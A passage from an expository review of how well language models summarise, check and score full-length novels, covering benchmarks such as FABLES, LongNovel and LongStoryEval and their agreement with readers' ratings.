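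A judge can spot some pacing problems from a single chapter, such as when chapter 15 consists of three conversations in which nobody decides anything. To tell whether the middle of the book is slower than the rest, it has to compare all thirty chapters. It can make this easier by writing a short note on the pace of each chapter and comparing the notes. But the judge will miss repetition if it relies on these notes. If chapter 15 covers the same material as the interrogation in chapter 9, it may be lively on its own and tedious only to someone who remembers chapter 9.

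A judge can assess the prose, the dialogue or the tension of a scene without combining information from across the book. A few pages are enough to form an opinion, and pages from several parts of the book will show whether the quality lasts. Judgments about themes are also fairly reliable, because a book's overall themes recur in many chapters and even the 2024 models usually recalled the main point of a section.

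Evidence about a book's tone is also spread across the book. In *PRELUDE*, annotators rejected a backstory in which a general from *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learns to march at magical speed, because the novel is largely realistic. A few chapters would make a reader suspicious of that backstory, but the reader would need the whole novel to establish that no general in it ever uses magic.

An editor using Yang and Jin's criteria may still get a useful score for writing from a judge that fails tests of combining information across a book. The judge's scores for plot and characters deserve much less trust, as does any overall score that depends heavily on them.

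## Whether models write and check book summaries faithfully

Unlike the questions in the tests described so far, a request for a summary doesn't specify what the model should look for. If the editor asks for a summary of the whole mystery, the model has to decide which events matter, including whether the burnt letter does. Writing a summary is therefore closer to judging a book than answering questions is. It also gives the editor a written record of what the model took from the text.

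To check a summary, a model receives a book and an existing summary and must decide whether the summary is *faithful*, meaning that the book supports every statement in it. This is a form of judging, but the model's answer is easier to mark than an opinion of a novel, because a reader can check the summary's statements against the book.

### Summaries of new novels

In early 2024, Kim, Chang and colleagues (*FABLES*, 2024) hired 14 readers to assess five models' summaries of 26 books the readers had already finished. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, and nearly all were novels from 2023 or 2024.

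The models used *hierarchical merging*, in which a model summarises the book one chunk at a time, then merges neighbouring summaries until only one remains, here about 600 tokens long. Three models used chunks of 2,048 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo used chunks of 100,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus used chunks of 180,000, so the entire book often fit in one input for these two.

GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled every claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave reasons and quotations. They also commented on each summary as a whole. A reader took about 11 hours to work through five summaries of one book. For two of the books, a second reader labelled the same 115 claims and agreed with the first on 91%.

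| Model | Tokens per stretch | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims | Partly supported claims | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 4.6% | 16.0% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 7.6% | 12.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 11.5% | 17.2% | 65.4% |

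GPT-4 summarized books as faithfully from short stretches of text as GPT-4 Turbo did from very long ones, so having more of a book at once did not guarantee a more faithful summary. Only four of the 130 summaries had no faulty claims, and Claude 3 Opus wrote none of those four. A summary makes about 23 claims, so even a model that gets 91% of claims right will usually make at least one mistake.

Most of the unfaithful claims concerned events (32%) or the state of a character or relationship (39%). In Mixtral's summary of Rebecca Ross's fantasy novel *Divine Rivals*, the father of a journalist named Roman pushes him to join the family business. The reader rejected this claim because the father bribes people to get Roman his dream job. A judge with the same misunderstanding would assess Roman's motives using events that aren't in the novel.

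Omissions are harder to interpret, because a 600-token summary is about one two-hundredth as long as the book and has to leave out nearly everything. The readers objected only to omissions they considered important. They found key events missing from 33 to 65% of summaries, depending on the model.

They also found that Claude 3 Opus gave too much space to the ending, at the expense of the beginning, in at least 20% of its summaries, compared with 7.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude's figure represents only about five summaries, but it comes from free-form comments, so readers may have noticed the problem in other summaries without mentioning it.

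Pages outside the story also distorted summaries. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* ends with the author's thanks to agents and editors. Another summary emphasized the "digital age" in a book with no modern setting, apparently because the last pages listed the author's social media accounts. For each model except Claude 3 Opus, such material affected 19 to 35% of summaries. An editor can avoid this by deleting the acknowledgements before giving a manuscript to a model.

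A model may be able to write a good summary of a famous book from memory, without using the text. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text of 25 well-known works with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries from the full text were generally better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* the summaries from memory were often better.

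### A coherent summary can be false

Before FABLES, the best-known measure of book summaries was BooookScore, from Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BOOOOKSCORE*. They had GPT-4 summarise 100 recent books and asked annotators to mark every confusing passage. From 1,193 marked passages they derived eight types of error, such as an unexplained character, a missing motive, a sudden jump in the story or a contradiction. GPT-4 then looked for these errors one sentence at a time:

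BooookScore = sentences with no coherence error ÷ all sentences

A 20-sentence summary with two confusing sentences scores 0.9. Human reviewers accepted 78% of the errors GPT-4 marked and 80% of those human annotators marked, so GPT-4 was about as precise as the annotators.

Neither GPT-4 nor the annotators had the book. If a summary of the editor's mystery wrongly says the cook burned the letter, and the rest of the summary is consistent with that, BooookScore can't detect the mistake. A faithful summary can also lose points, for example by reporting a contradiction that is in the novel itself. Chang and colleagues said explicitly that they did not directly evaluate faithfulness.

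When Claude 2 worked through books 88,000 tokens at a time, its summaries scored about 0.90 to 0.91, among the best in the study. Yet its summary of *A History of Burning*, Janika Oza's novel about several generations of a family, left out the first generation's whole story in favour of the ending. It also named the wrong woman as one character's mother.

### Faithfulness by position

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether models make more mistakes about some parts of an input than others. They used six collections of scientific papers, abstracts, news articles and other documents. Most inputs had five documents or sections, totaling a few thousand words. The longest had 100 documents and about 88,000 words, close to the length of the editor's mystery.

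A summary that omits a document is not wrong about it, so the researchers had to separate faithfulness from coverage. They did this in three steps:

1. A small checking model called MiniCheck scores each sentence of the summary against every document.
2. The researchers attribute the sentence to the document that supports it best, and keep that score.
3. They average the scores of all sentences attributed to the same position.

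Suppose a summary has five sentences, and each correctly reports a different document out of five. Scoring the whole summary against each document would suggest that it is only 20% faithful to any of them, whereas this method gives the full score at all five positions. However, the method may give a low score to a sentence that correctly combines two documents, because neither document supports it alone.

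In four of the six collections, most models were least faithful to the middle documents. Among the exceptions, Mixtral models were most faithful to the opening, especially on scientific papers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better in the middle of the 100-document inputs than at the ends. Its average there was still lower than that of GPT-4o or Claude.

The middle documents might simply have been harder to summarise, so the researchers also moved the most important documents to different places and had GPT-4o summarise them again. These are its faithfulness scores out of 100:

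| Collection | Original order | Most important first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News articles | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst place in only two of the five collections. The largest effect by far was in the novel-length inputs, where GPT-4o scored 22 points higher with the important documents at the end than at the beginning. Wan and colleagues suspect that models focus on the end once an input is long enough. This matches what readers noticed in the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, and it would be a problem when a novel's crucial clue is in chapter 3.

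Where information appears in a document also affects whether a summary includes it. *ARC* (2025) found that models summarising long legal cases drew mostly on the beginning and end. In one collection, the reference summaries did not show this pattern, so the models' emphasis did not merely reflect where the important arguments were. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that models also cited too little evidence from the middle. Training them on documents with shuffled sections could reduce this bias but made the citations less accurate.

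Wan and colleagues tried several remedies on GPT-4o. Telling it to focus on the first or last documents helped somewhat with those documents. Telling it to focus on the middle documents helped with those in two collections, but in one of the two, telling it to focus on the last documents helped more with the middle ones. In a third collection, telling it to focus on the first documents worked best for the middle ones.

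More elaborate methods did worse than the ordinary prompt. One was hierarchical merging. Another summarised the documents in every possible order and combined the results, which takes 120 summaries for five documents and makes no sense for the chapters of a novel. A third updated a running summary after each document. The model tended either to keep the existing summary or to concentrate on the latest document, so a bias towards the end replaced the weakness in the middle. Incremental judging has the same structure, so an editor has reason to check whether chapter 15 still influences the review once the model has read chapter 30.

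### Checking claims against the whole book

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace their readers. They took 723 claims about seven books, of which readers had marked 69 as unfaithful and 654 as faithful, and asked models to label each one. They reported *F1*, which combines precision p, the share of flagged claims that really are false, with recall r, the share of false claims that the model flags:

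F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

The last two rows of this table show what a checker would score if it gave the same answer every time:

| Checker | Evidence it received | F1, false claims | F1, faithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages from a word search | 0.249 | 0.779 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Passages quoted by the reader | 0.259 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 0.386 | 0.932 |
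| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 0.582 | 0.955 |
| Rejects every claim | – | 0.174 | 0 |
| Accepts every claim | – | 0 | 0.950 |

Models checked claims much more accurately with the whole book than with passages that readers had picked out, partly because short quotations often contain "she" or "he" without a name. But the high scores for faithful claims are weak evidence that a model can check claims, since a checker that accepted everything would score 0.950. On false claims, Claude 3 Opus scored well above chance but was still too unreliable to replace a reader. About 75% of the false claims that the models accepted required evidence from several places in the book, compared with 63% of all the false claims about those books.

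Neither model found any of the false claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries. There were very few such claims, so this is only weak evidence that a model may be bad at checking its own work.

*Balanced accuracy* is easier to interpret than F1 when faithful texts greatly outnumber faulty ones:

balanced accuracy = (share of faithful texts accepted + share of faulty texts rejected) / 2

A checker that accepts every claim scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, as does one that rejects every claim or guesses at random. Under ordinary accuracy, the checker that accepts every claim would score 90% on the FABLES claims.

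Wan and colleagues used this measure to test GPT-4o as a checker on eight collections of human-labelled summaries. Given the whole source, it averaged 0.641. They then reordered the source documents in five of the collections without changing the summaries, which should make no difference to a checker. Moving the most relevant documents to the middle lowered balanced accuracy from 0.634 to 0.574 on chemistry papers, but raised it from 0.801 to 0.839 on medical ones. Order evidently affected accuracy, but the evidence that models do worst with material in the middle is weaker for checking summaries than for writing them.

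The researchers recommend checking a summary sentence against each document separately and accepting it if any one document supports it. This method scored 0.633 on average, almost as good as using the full source, and its results can't depend on the order of the documents. It would work badly for a mystery in which no single chapter supports the statement that the housekeeper knew the heir's name before the murder.

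### LongNovel

*LongNovel* (2026), a newer test of how well models check summaries, uses passages of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens, each a run of consecutive chapters from a Chinese novel or an English classic. The longest passages are somewhat shorter than the editor's mystery. The model receives a passage and a summary, scores the summary from 0 to 5 for consistency, and explains any errors. A score of 2 or less counts as judging the summary faulty.

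The benchmark covers eight types of error. In the editor's mystery, the housekeeper reads one letter and burns it before the murder to protect the heir, who is the victim's nephew. A summary could get this wrong in any of the following ways:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Entity | The cook burns the letter. |
| Number | The housekeeper burns three letters. |
| Relationship | The heir is the victim's son. |
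| Logical inversion | The housekeeper does not read the letter. |
| Event | The housekeeper hides the letter under a floorboard. |
| Time order | The housekeeper burns the letter after the murder. |
| Cause | The housekeeper burns the letter to conceal a debt. |
| Fabrication | The housekeeper confesses to the vicar. |

The researchers had models insert errors into summaries written by people so that every type of error was well represented. They also collected ordinary summaries by three models to include naturally occurring mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 assessed these, and Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision.

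The test set has 600 summaries, half of them faulty: 200 at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones. The columns for each length show balanced accuracy:

| Model | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 | Faulty summaries caught, shortest → longest | Faithful summaries accepted, shortest → longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 73% → 82% | 84% → 84% |
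| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 | 77% → 78% | 80% → 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 75% → 68% | 76% → 66% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 58% → 36% | 93% → 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 | 20% → 32% | 98% → 84% |

Four of the five models scored lower at the longest length than at the shortest, but for different reasons. GPT-5.2-chat caught as many faulty summaries as it did at the shortest length but wrongly rejected more faithful ones. DeepSeek-v3 accepted almost everything, including nearly two thirds of the faulty summaries. Its balanced accuracy was the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 100,000 tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unreliable both at catching faulty summaries and at accepting faithful ones.

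The changes with text length are uncertain. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.65 to 0.82 for GPT-5.2-chat and from 0.75 to 0.90 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. Claude's fall of 0.085 is about one and a half standard errors, and the other two models' changes are less than one standard error. The summaries also differ between lengths, so DeepSeek-v4-flash's rise doesn't show that a longer text helped it. The gap of 0.16 between DeepSeek-v4-flash and Claude at the longest length is much less likely to be due to chance.

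Another limitation is that models decided 232 of the 600 labels, and those models may make the same mistakes as the ones being tested. Two people reviewed 204 of the summaries and agreed closely, but they compared a faulty version with a faithful one, which is easier than assessing one summary alone. Some of the English passages come from novels as famous as *Sense and Sensibility*, so models may also have relied on memory.

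Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens fell from 0.670 to 0.480 when the summary came before the passage instead of after it. GPT-5.2-chat's fell by only 0.03. Balanced accuracy can fall below chance because the benchmark counts a reply without a valid score as wrong. Claude once responded to a 100,000-token passage with a long plot synopsis and did not judge the summary.

Models were best at finding wrong events and numbers, and worst at finding errors in time order and cause. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of the number errors but only 36% of the time-order errors. A single sentence may be enough to show that a number is wrong, but a model has to find two events to check their order. The same weakness would make it hard for a judge to notice that the housekeeper refers to the murder before anyone has discovered it.

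Checking a summary in small pieces, each against the most relevant part of the text, raised GPT-5.2-chat's score slightly at 64,000 tokens, to 0.830, but lowered DeepSeek-v3's to 0.510. DeepSeek-v3's score fell because the procedure rejects a summary if any piece fails. If its mistakes are independent, a checker that correctly accepts 95% of faithful pieces will accept a faithful 20-piece summary only 36% of the time.

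### Misreading the book and misjudging a paraphrase

A wrong verdict on a summary, like one on a single claim about a novel, can come from misreading the book or from applying the wrong standard. The explanations in LongNovel contain clear cases of both.

In one Chinese historical novel, an emperor leads 40,000 soldiers against a rebellion in the city of Le'an, while another 70,000 have already left for a war in the south. A summary gives the force at Le'an as 70,000. DeepSeek-v4 gave the summary 5 out of 5 and found no errors. Both numbers were in the passage, but the model failed to match them with the right armies, even at the shortest length. Qwen3-32B made a similar mistake on a 64,000-token passage, accepting a summary that attributed one character's supernatural talent to another.

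Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite kind of error. In one novel, a seer tells an ally that his own plans are in motion and that all that remains is to "just wait quietly." According to the summary, the seer told the ally to wait for the right moment. Claude quoted the line correctly but rejected the summary on the grounds that the line meant the seer had already begun to act. It also labeled a remark about the phrase "eldest brother" a number error, although it agreed that the man was the eldest brother.

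A false alarm can come from misreading the text as well as from excessive strictness. InternLM2.5-20B rejected a faithful summary on the grounds that two children had not lived in an orphanage, but in the passage they discuss why they ran away from it.

People who write checking instructions try to prevent overly strict verdicts. The instructions for HAMLET, the test of how well models recall themes and details, allow paraphrases, reasonable inferences and anything the text clearly implies. LongNovel's human reviewers followed similar rules, which also allowed simplified motives and vague descriptions of events. Readers can still disagree when applying these rules, for example about whether "the housekeeper burned the letter out of loyalty" simplifies a motive or invents one.

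An editor can often tell the two kinds of error apart by asking the judge to quote the passage behind its objection. If the quotation is right and the objection is petty, clearer instructions may help. If the judge quotes the wrong scene, or describes one that isn't in the book, changing the standard won't fix the problem. LongNovel also includes replies in which Qwen3-8B described an error and still gave a passing score of 3, so the editor should read the explanation even when the verdict is favourable.

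### From a faithful summary to a score

Suppose the judge's summary of the mystery explains that the housekeeper had read the letter and therefore knew the heir's name. The judge has then connected chapter 3 with chapter 28 without being prompted by a claim or question. This is better evidence of integration than a correct answer about the letter, though it doesn't show that the connection affects the score.

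If the summary leaves the letter out, the judge may have missed it or may have had no room for it. The editor can find out which by asking the judge about the letter in a separate request.

A faithful summary can still hide a book's faults. If a man murdered earlier in the book eats breakfast in chapter 15, a summary that omits the breakfast contains no false statement but makes the plot seem sounder than it is. Summaries also convey little about prose, dialogue or pace, so two novels with the same events could have nearly identical summaries and deserve very different ratings.

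Success at checking summaries doesn't show that a model uses the entire book when judging it either, because the summary gives the model a list of statements to compare with the book. DeepSeek-v4-flash caught 82% of faulty summaries of 100,000-token passages, but that figure doesn't measure how often it would notice a contradiction within the novel, or how many stars it would deduct for one.

A summary is still an easy way to check whether the judge neglects parts of the book. The editor can ask the judge for a 600-word summary of the mystery, mark which chapter each statement comes from, and compare it with a summary by someone who knows the book. If 15 of the judge's 23 statements concern the last five chapters and only 8 of the person's do, the judge is giving the ending more space than the plot requires. The editor should then damage an earlier chapter and see whether the judge's score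 changes.

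## How one score for a whole book compares with readers' ratings

The fifth premise of the argument for one-pass scores is that a judge whose scores agree with readers' ratings must have used the whole book. Before evaluating that inference, it helps to know how closely the scores and ratings agree. LongStoryEval seems to be the only large collection of full-length novels with published results for one-pass judging.

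### Results on LongStoryEval

Yang and Jin set aside 150 of their 600 novels, covering a range of genres and ratings, as a test set. They compared models' scores for these books with their average Goodreads ratings. They used the other 450 novels and 176,000 reader reviews to train their own judge, NovelCritique. It is a version of the small open-weight model Llama 3.1-8B that scores a book from a summary and excerpts.

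They tried one-pass judging with two models. The table gives Kendall's tau between overall scores and readers' ratings, multiplied by 100:

| Procedure | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass (shorter novels only) | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Incremental | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Summary-based | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Aggregation-based | 15.2 | 15.1 |

NovelCritique reached 27.7. Leaving ties aside, random guessing would put 50% of pairs of books in the same order as readers. GPT-4o got about 53% when it scored each book in one pass and 58% when it scored chapter by chapter, while NovelCritique got 64%.

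One-pass judging did especially badly on plot and characters. For both models, its scores on these criteria tracked readers' ratings 11 to 13 points less closely than scores from aggregation-based judging did. For writing, the difference was only about 2 points. This pattern would be expected if the models had trouble combining distant chapters, since judging prose depends less on doing so. However, agreement with readers on writing was poor under every procedure, so it had less room to fall.

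The models' written comments were also weak. Yang and Jin report that one-pass reviews were often generic and missed what was particular to a story, even when the prompt asked for a summary first. A comment such as "the pacing is uneven at times" fits most novels, and a judge can write it without finding a slow chapter.

### How much the one-pass result proves

The result is weaker evidence against one-pass judging than the table suggests, partly because there were few books. If a judge's scores had nothing to do with readers' ratings, chance alone would typically move tau away from zero by about

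√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

where n is the number of books. For 150 books this is 0.055, or 5.5 points on the scale of the table. The one-pass judges scored only the novels that fitted into 128,000 tokens. If half of the test set qualified, the typical error would be about 8 points. A tau of 5.5 is then compatible with no agreement at all, but also with the 15 points that aggregation-based judging achieved. Getting a similar result from DeepSeek-v2.5 adds little, because both models scored the same books.

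The procedures also covered different books. The other rows of the table include long novels that the one-pass judges did not score, and readers' ratings may be easier or harder to predict for short novels than for long ones. A fair comparison would apply all four procedures to the same short novels.

Variation in scores between runs probably explains little of the gap. Yang and Jin averaged five runs for GPT-4o, which removes most of the randomness. Noise could still reduce a correlation from 15.2 to 5.5 only if GPT-4o's score for a single book varied almost six times as much between runs as its typical scores vary between books. That is possible if GPT-4o gives nearly every novel the same mark, but then the bigger problem is that it barely distinguishes between books.

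The age of the models matters more. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v2.5 date from 2024, and a novel of average length nearly filled their context windows. At a quarter of that length, GPT-4o was already missing planted facts when the question shared no words with the facts. Models from 2026 are much better at finding and connecting passages, so the figure of 5.5 is weak evidence of how they would do.

All the correlations are low, even for procedures that never put a whole novel into one input, so something besides long inputs must limit agreement with readers. One factor seems to be whether the model has learned how readers tend to rate a book with a given kind of summary. With summary-based judging, the ordinary Llama 3.1-8B reached a tau of 12.4. NovelCritique, the version trained on readers' reviews, more than doubled that without receiving any more of each book.

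Goodreads users gave *Remedial Magic*, a fantasy romance, an average of 2.9 stars, and *Mind Games*, a romantic thriller, 4.35. GPT-4o gave their plots 3.5 and 4.0, a gap of half a star compared with almost one and a half among readers. Yang and Jin found that many models focused on a story's strengths and gave good scores to books that readers disliked. Asking the models for both advantages and disadvantages made them too harsh instead.

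### ChangJuan and the value of more text

Figures for the ChangJuan collection are much higher. Yang and colleagues tested judges on 90 recent Chinese novels, using ratings from Douban, China's largest book review site. When GPT-5 judged from a summary of about 4,096 tokens and three excerpts, its tau was 45.6, so it ordered about 73% of pairs of novels the way readers did. With aggregation-based judging, in which GPT-5 received the full text in segments, its tau was 43.7.

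The researchers also tried giving the judge the detailed summaries of all the segments, without compressing them into one:

| Judge | Full text in segments | Detailed summaries | Compressed summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 42.8 | 35.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 21.4 | 24.8 |

With 90 books, chance typically moves tau by about 7 points, so the differences between the full text and the compressed summary are negligible. The detailed summaries contain more of each story than the compressed one, but DeepSeek-Chat agreed with readers less when given them. GPT-5 handled the extra detail well, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its better understanding of long inputs. This is a modest reason to expect that one-pass judging has improved too.

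The standard prompt's instruction to give more weight to whatever matters most in a book's genre made more difference than the amount of text. Without that instruction, GPT-5's tau fell from 45.6 to 40.3 and DeepSeek-Chat's from 42.5 to 32.8, although both judges still received the same material about each book.

GPT-5's scores on separate criteria also raise doubts about what its overall score reflects. Its language scores had a tau of 39.5 with readers' overall ratings and its plot scores only 15.9, even though it had a summary of the entire plot and just three excerpts of the prose. Yang and colleagues also estimated readers' own opinions of each criterion from their comments. These opinions matched the overall ratings about equally well, at 28.1 for language and 29.3 for plot. They found that models, especially weaker ones, tended to retell the plot instead of assessing it. A judge can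 therefore agree fairly well with readers overall even when its opinion of the plot is a poor guide to theirs.

None of these figures comes from one-pass judging. Despite its label, the "Whole Content" row in the paper's results repeats the summary-based figures, for comparison with judges that received only a title and premise. Yang and colleagues say they leave one-pass judging to future work because models still have difficulty understanding extremely long texts.

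Only comparisons within one collection can show which procedure is better. With summary-based judging, GPT-4o scored 13.4 on the English novels and 40.1 on the Chinese ones, where the readers were different and the procedure had been improved. Comparing GPT-5's 45.6 with GPT-4o's 5.5 therefore doesn't show that judging from a summary works eight times better than judging from the whole book.

### Agreement on short fiction

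Short stories can help separate the difficulty of reading a long text from the difficulty of judging fiction. Wang and colleagues asked ten models to score 500 complete works of fiction in English and Chinese, reading each in one pass. The texts were far shorter than novels, with the English ones averaging about 6,300 words, or roughly 8,500 tokens. Two trained annotators had rated each text.

For overall quality in English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the annotators' ratings, compared with 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.27 for GPT-4o. If scores and ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.27 corresponds to a tau of about 17 on the scale used above. GPT-4o therefore did about as well on complete short works as on novels it scored chapter by chapter, and better than on novels it scored in one pass. The texts and raters differ too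 much for a firm conclusion, but the results are consistent with length being part of the problem.

Even so, agreement can be low when the texts are short. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a model judge's ratings of 100 human-written short stories with human ratings. Kendall's tau, again multiplied by 100, was 31 for how elaborate the stories were, 23 for creativity and 1 for surprise. The judge gave nearly every story top marks for creativity, averaging 4.90 out of 5 compared with the human raters' 3.16, so its scores could hardly rank the stories.

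A mismatch between a judge's scores and readers' ratings is therefore weak evidence that the judge failed to read the book, because it may have followed every event but applied different standards. Having the judge work out how the events fit together seems to improve agreement somewhat. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which a model mapped the causes and effects in a story before scoring it. Correlation with human ratings rose by 3.6 to 16.6% of its previous value, which would raise a tau of 20 to between 21 and 23.

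### Fiction that starts well and ends badly

Wang and colleagues also asked their annotators to highlight well-written and poorly written passages. In the stories written by models, the good passages were mostly in the first 40 to 60% of the text. Human authors kept up the same quality throughout. The researchers suggest that the models' later chapters got worse partly because they repeated earlier material.

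The models were GPT-4o and a small model trained for long texts, and no story was longer than 20,000 words or Chinese characters. Newer models may keep up their quality for longer, and nobody knows whether the decline would continue across 90,000 words. But the decline is a serious problem for any judge that relies on openings.

Suppose the editor receives two manuscripts, one by a person that deserves 3.8 stars throughout, and one by a model whose first half deserves 4.2 and whose second half deserves 2.6. A judge that weights the halves equally gives the model's manuscript 3.4 and ranks it below the person's. If the first half counts for more than 75% of the score, the model's manuscript ranks higher. At 80%, for example, it gets 3.9.

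The editor might not discover this bias by testing the judge on published novels. If published novels that open well usually end well too, a judge whose score barely depends on the second half can still match readers' ratings. It would then fail on machine-written drafts, which most need automatic judging because there are so many of them.

GPT-4o and GLM-4, the two models that both wrote and judged fiction in this study, gave machine-written fiction higher scores than people did, and each scored its own work especially generously. A preference for good openings could explain this, but so could a preference for the way models write. Tutone and colleagues found similarly generous scoring of very short stories. Their judge gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity, although human raters saw no significant difference between those stories and human-written ones.

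Yang and Jin noticed that in incremental judging, a good or bad assessment of the early chapters tended to persist. Problems in later chapters did not lower a good assessment much. In the editor's mystery, a charming first ten chapters could keep the assessment high even if the solution makes no sense. A judge that scores chapters separately may instead miss the repetition that weakens later chapters.

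### Scores from newer models

No published study appears to have compared one-pass scores from 2026 models with readers' ratings of full-length novels. The closest studies use machine-written stories, combine scores in other ways, or cover only one book.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) presents a memory system for models that write long fiction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the resulting stories, each with 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words. The original version of the writing test used relied heavily on human annotation, which the researchers replaced with 16 criteria that a model could apply to every story. Each story's score combined 14 verdicts on single chapters with one verdict on the whole story.

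In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini gave whole-story scores to machine-written stories of 20 and 100 pages. People then read the relevant parts of the stories and decided whether the text justified the judge's reasoning. This test is easier to pass than agreement with independent ratings, because a reader might accept equally sensible arguments for giving the same story 3 stars or 4 stars.

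A novelist's blog post, *Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, describes true one-pass judging. The author gave Gemini 3 a 450,000-word novel, roughly 600,000 tokens, and asked for a grade. The model gave it 87 out of 100 and identified minor weaknesses the author already knew about, which suggests it had access to at least some of the relevant passages. But the author thought the true grade might be as low as 65. A single book also can't show whether a judge ranks books as readers do.

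The missing experiment would not cost much, since the input for Claude Fable 5.2 to read 150 LongStoryEval novels of average length once is about $145. Getting suitable novels is harder. Yang and Jin released only summaries because of copyright, so other researchers would have to buy the books. They would also need newer books, because models trained since 2024 may have learned the reviews of the original 600. Yang and Jin offer an anonymised version of their test set to reduce this problem, but it contains only summaries with names and places replaced, so it can't be used for one-pass judging.

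Such a study should score the same books with a summary-based judge built on the same model. If both judges agree equally well with readers, the extra text has not improved the ranking, even if the model can answer direct questions about it.

### Whether agreement with readers is enough

An editor may object that it doesn't matter how much of the book a judge uses if its scores predict what readers will think. The editor could use those scores to choose manuscripts, just as an insurer can set a premium from a driver's age and accident history without watching the driver on the road.

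An informal experiment with essays gives this reply some support. *I've Solved Content Discovery!* used 57 entries of under 8,000 words from a review contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each scored every essay in ten pairings with other essays. The averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with readers' preferences, and four of the five finalists were among the judges' top five. The article proposes using such scores to find good writing by people with few followers. That use requires only a ranking, and someone can still read the top-ranked essays.

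Even moderate agreement with readers makes a judge useful when there are too many manuscripts for an editor to read. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 manuscripts is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The manuscript the judge scores highest is expected to be 3.2 × r standard deviations above the average, where r is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and readers' ratings. At GPT-5's correlation of 0.665 on the Chinese novels, that would be about 2.1 standard deviations.

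This works only if the new manuscripts resemble the books used to measure the agreement. Suppose readers' ratings depend on two independent qualities. A is the appeal of the premise and style, which a judge can pick up from a few pages, and B is how well the story holds together over the whole book. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and

rating = 0.8A + 0.6B

in standard deviations from the average. A judge that measures A perfectly and knows nothing about B will have a correlation of 0.8 with readers. That is higher than GPT-5's 0.665, though the judge has no idea whether any of the plots make sense.

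Now the editor asks the same judge to compare two drafts of the mystery. In one, the housekeeper reads the letter and the solution works, while in the other the letter burns unopened. Both drafts have the same premise and style, so A is the same and the judge can only guess which is better. Agreement with readers' ratings across different books doesn't show that a judge can compare versions of one book, which is what a writer who wants feedback needs. The same problem arises when someone generates a thousand drafts from one prompt and wants the best one, because all the drafts share a premise.

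The numbers in this example are invented, but simple programs have predicted readers' opinions from features that can be measured without understanding the plot. *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language* (2017) used features of the text, including sentence structures, to predict how literary a novel seemed to readers. *Book Success Prediction with Pretrained Sentence Embeddings and Readability Scores* (2020) used numerical representations of sentences and measures of reading difficulty to predict whether a book's average Goodreads rating was at least 3.5.

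Agreement between the judge's scores and readers' ratings can also break down once people use the score as a target. If a developer trains a model to write novels that a judge rates highly, and the judge measures only premise and prose, theновels will improve in those respects while their plots stay the same. The judge's scores will rise much faster than readers' ratings, and the correlation measured on earlier books will no longer apply.

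Whether agreement is enough therefore depends on the purpose of the judging. It may be enough for a publisher that wants a first selection from very different manuscripts and has people read the best ones. It may also be enough for comparing writing systems. According to the survey of narrative methods, model judges rank systems much as people do, although their agreement on individual stories is only moderate to weak. Averaging over many stories cancels out much of the error. An editor who wants to know whether chapter 28 works has no set of stories to average over, so the error remains.

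### Average ratings as a standard

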